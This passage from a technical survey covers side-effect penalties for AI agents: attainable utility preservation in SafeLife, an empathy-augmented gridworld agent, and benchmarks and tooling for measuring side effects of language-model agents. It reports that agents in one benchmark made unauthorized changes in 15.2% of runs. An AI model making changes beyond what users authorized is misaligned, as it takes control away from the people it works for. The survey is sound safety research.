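Turner and colleagues brought attainable utility preservation to SafeLife in 2020. The earlier version had used a set of random auxiliary rewards in gridworlds with dozens of states. SafeLife has billions of states, and an agent would need far too much experience to learn Q-values for rewards that assign an unrelated random number to each observation. They used a single auxiliary reward instead, in three stages:

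1. The agent explores at random for 100,000 steps. The recorded screens train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each screen to one number and tries to rebuild the screen from it.
2. That number becomes the auxiliary reward, and the agent spends a million steps learning Q-values for it.
3. The agent trains for another 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus λ · | Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅) |, where Q is the auxiliary value.

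The penalty is computed at each step from two outputs of a network, without simulating an undisturbed world. SafeLife simulates that world only to score the agent afterwards.

They compared this agent with four others. Two had no penalty, one using PPO and the other DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network. Another used a random projection of the screen instead of the autoencoder. The last, called Naive, was penalized for differences from the starting state. The table compares the attainable utility agent with plain PPO on the four tasks, three of which are static.

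| Task | Reward | Side effects | Naive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | Higher than PPO | 28% of PPO's | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Create patterns, more green cells | Lower than PPO | 63% of PPO's | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% of PPO's | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 111% of PPO's | 39% of PPO's | Usually no reward at all |

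In a static level the starting state is also the baseline state, so the Naive penalty closely tracks what SafeLife scores. This explains the penalty's good safety results in the first three rows. Only the last task has a world that changes by itself. Attainable utility preservation did well on that task, while the Naive agent wandered about.

The penalty reduced reward only slightly on most tasks. The reduction was larger on the static task with more green cells, where the agent also took about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 for PPO. The penalty increased computing time from 6 to 8 GPU-hours per training run, while DQN without a penalty took 16.

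Some of the results remain hard to explain. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one, even though a small gridworld had required about five. Turner and colleagues suspect that the values of different rewards rise and fall together, so breaking a pattern lowers most of them and any single reward is enough. That would not explain why four or eight did worse. If they are right, the random projection should also have worked, but it clearly reduced side effects only in the task with spawners. Raising λ made the agent more cautious and eventually stopped it from moving.

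The main comparison tested agents on the same eight levels they had trained on. In separate runs with a new level in every episode, every setting of the method still caused fewer side effects than PPO, but side effects generally increased with the number of levels.

### Later agents

These experiments are old, and very small by present standards. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also used SafeLife, whose per-step side-effect signal it used to train a separate safety agent that could generalize to other tasks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the one-step comparison to language-model agents as they choose actions, using ratings from smaller models instead of Q-values.

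Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, went back to small gridworlds to study a conflict between avoiding side effects and helping someone. The conflict appears in a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their agent has to reach a goal in a 7-by-5 grid, where vats may block the way and a person may be trapped in one. The task reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.01 per step, and it includes nothing for vats or people.

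The agent learns values Qᵢ for 30 random rewards, which the researchers call imaginary spaces. Its side-effect penalty is the average loss of value compared with doing nothing for one step, so it combines the stepwise baseline with the truncated difference. A second term, for empathy, applies the same 30 value functions to the other person's position and rewards the agent for raising those values. This works because the agent also gets stuck if it walks into a vat, so it learns that being in a vat is bad for almost any aim.

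The values don't come from ordinary Q-learning. Their update is

Qᵢ(s, a) ← max[ Qᵢ(s, a), Rᵢ(s, a) + γ max Qᵢ(z, b) ]

so an estimate can rise but never fall. In a deterministic grid this is harmless if the estimates start low. In a random environment each entry would keep the luckiest outcome the agent had ever seen, and the penalty would ignore most risks.

The table gives results from the last 100 training episodes for four of the six grids, two with a trapped person and two without.

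| Grid and measure | Task reward only | With penalty | With empathy | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, nobody trapped: share of vats left | 0.038 | 0.995 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
| C-shaped, nobody trapped: share of vats left | 0.499 | 0.666 | 0.497 | 0.666 |
| Basic, person trapped: rescue rate | 0.987 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Rescue with detour: rescue rate | 0.035 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
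| Rescue with detour: share of vats left | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.561 | 0.519 |

In the basic grid with a trapped person, the agent without a penalty rescues the person by accident, because it smashes the vat that is in its way. Adding the penalty prevents the rescue. The person would have stayed in the vat if the agent had done nothing, so the penalty treats smashing the vat as a loss and doesn't penalize leaving the person inside. Adding the empathy term restores the rescue.

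The evidence that the combined agent also spares other vats is weaker. Tong and colleagues say that it takes a longer route to avoid smashing an extra vat, but in the last row it leaves slightly fewer vats standing than the agent with empathy alone. They compared their method with DQN and an earlier empathy method, but not with the original attainable utility preservation or the future task method.

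### Default runs in software environments

Recent benchmarks measure the side effects of language-model agents that edit files, databases and calendars, but they use simpler comparisons than a baseline run. A baseline run seems easy to do for these agents, since a designer can often copy the whole environment.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of the changes the user had authorized. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a change outside the list. Checking changes against a list doesn't require a baseline policy, but somebody has to write the list for each task.

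*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) uses a starting-state baseline, comparing the final database with the starting one and ignoring columns that change by themselves, such as timestamps. This works in a test database because nobody else is using it, so the records would have stayed the same if the agent had done nothing. In a live database, this method would count other people's edits as the agent's.

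Khurdi also found that damage varied from run to run. In the development tests, for combinations of model and task that sometimes caused damage, a single run would show none 80% of the time. Training an agent on such a comparison would therefore require many runs to estimate the expected penalty.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a closer match to a default run, although it does so to score diagnoses of failure. Its agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop. After an agent fails, another model picks one step of the run and proposes a different action. The program restores the exact state before that step, makes the change, and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action and subtracts that success rate from the rate with the change. On 62 failures, the changes proposed by the best of 13 models raised the success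 rate by 51.3 percentage points.

The same procedure would compute a stepwise penalty if the replacement action were "do nothing" and a deviation measure were used instead of the success check. Its rollouts would follow the agent's own policy, as Lindner and colleagues suggested. A language model would so have to generate several continuations at each step, which takes far more compute than simulating a few idle steps in a gridworld.

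Copying the environment no longer takes the most computing time. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves and restores only what has changed in an agent's files and running programs. Saving takes 10.83 milliseconds and restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds, compared with about 1.07 seconds and 0.42 seconds in E2B, an existing system. The failed runs in *ReplayRCA* averaged 66 steps. Saving and restoring once per step would add about 99 seconds to such a run with E2B and less than one second with DeltaBox.

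If the environment can't be copied, the designer needs a model of it. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models write programs that simulate nine simple games. Of 135 programs, 134 passed the technical checks, but only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference version. The paper lists attainable utility preservation and reachability penalties among the methods that depend on a model of the environment. A baseline simulated with a faulty program would still produce a penalty value, with no sign that anything was wrong.

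Predicting events directly with a language model has a related weakness. According to *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), language models are poor at simulating situations that are not in the record of past events. Once an agent has acted, that record does not include what would have happened if it had done nothing.

### What each formulation needs

In the table, |S| is the number of environment states and T is the number of time steps. The state sizes exclude any clock the agent needs because its episode has a fixed length. The last column gives the largest relevant test in this and earlier sections.

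| Formulation | What it needs | Size of the agent's state | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A copy of the first state | \|S\| | SafeLife, levels of 26 × 26 cells |
| Initial inaction with a clock | A clock and one recorded run of inaction, in a deterministic environment | \|S\| × T | Worked examples only |
| Initial inaction with a reward machine | A machine that tracks the baseline | \|S\| × number of machine states | Worked examples only; other tasks on a 25 × 25 grid |
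| Initial inaction with a baseline run | A one-step model of inaction, or a full simulator if the worlds must share chance events | Up to \|S\|² | Soko-coin-3, with neural values and a policy that sees only the real state |
| Stepwise inaction with relative reachability | A one-step model of inaction and learned reachabilities | \|S\| | The small gridworlds of 2018 |
| Attainable utility, single step | Learned Q-values | \|S\| | SafeLife, with billions of states |
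| Attainable utility with rollouts | Learned Q-values and a one-step model of inaction | \|S\| | A small gridworld with an off switch |
| Distance between occupancy measures | Runs of both policies and a trained discriminator | \|S\| | Simulators of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing |
| Future tasks without a baseline | Learned values for many goals | \|S\| | Soko-coin-3, with neural values |
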